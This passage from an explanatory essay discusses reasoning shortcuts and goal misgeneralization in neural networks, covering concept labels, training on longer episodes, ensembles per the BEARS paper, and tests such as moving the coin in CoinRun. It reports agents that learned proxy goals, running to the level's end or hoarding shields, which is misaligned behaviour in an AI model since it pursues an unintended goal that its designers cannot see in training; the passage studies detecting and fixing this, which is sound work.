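Adding the missing situation helps a little, but it only stops the network from outputting "neither" when both are present. Labelling pedestrians leaves four possibilities. Three are still wrong about red lights when a pedestrian is present, but none is wrong about pedestrians, so the ambulance would be safe. Labelling a few concepts can therefore be enough if someone knows which ones the next task will depend on.

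Labels were less effective on the real driving scenes, where they raised the F1 score for concepts from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the score for actions from 71.4 to 68.2. Many labels for the concepts behind left turns were also wrong. Reading concepts separately is harder when they all appear in one photograph. Even with separate digits, shortcuts came back when Marconato and colleagues trained networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. For one method, the F1 score for digits stayed at 0.1 with either concept labels or a penalty that spread the network's predictions over more digits, but rose to 88 with both.

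Adding more varied training cases eliminates only the wrong rules that those cases contradict. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and learned to value shields too highly. In longer episodes, it kept collecting them after all the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this, because the agent then experienced a world without monsters. But the designer has to foresee which situation is missing, and many conditions never change during training.

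A designer who can't exclude the wrong rules can try to keep several candidate rules and look for where they disagree. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes that a driving network which can't tell pedestrians from red lights should give each a probability of one half. The car still stops, and users can see that they shouldn't trust either concept. One way to get such probabilities is to train several networks and average their predictions.

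This works only if the networks learn different rules. The CoinRun agents consistently ran to the end of the level, whatever random numbers their training started from, so a group of them would agree on the wrong goal. Ross and colleagues avoided this with their image classifiers by penalizing each new network for using the pixels earlier ones had relied on. A system that asks a person for help whenever its networks disagree may also ask too often to be useful.

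Tests that break a suspected correlation don't change what a model learns, but they can reveal a wrong rule before anyone relies on the model. Each test can distinguish only between rules that would lead to different behavior in it. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents weren't pursuing it, but finding out whether they were heading for the wall or just running right required a second test, with the permeable wall.

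Someone also has to suspect the correlation first. For systems with written rules and a fixed list of concepts, a program called countrss can estimate the number of possible reasoning shortcuts before training, so the designer can learn of the risk without having a particular shortcut in mind. An agent that learns from the screen has no such list, so a person still has to think of moving the coin.
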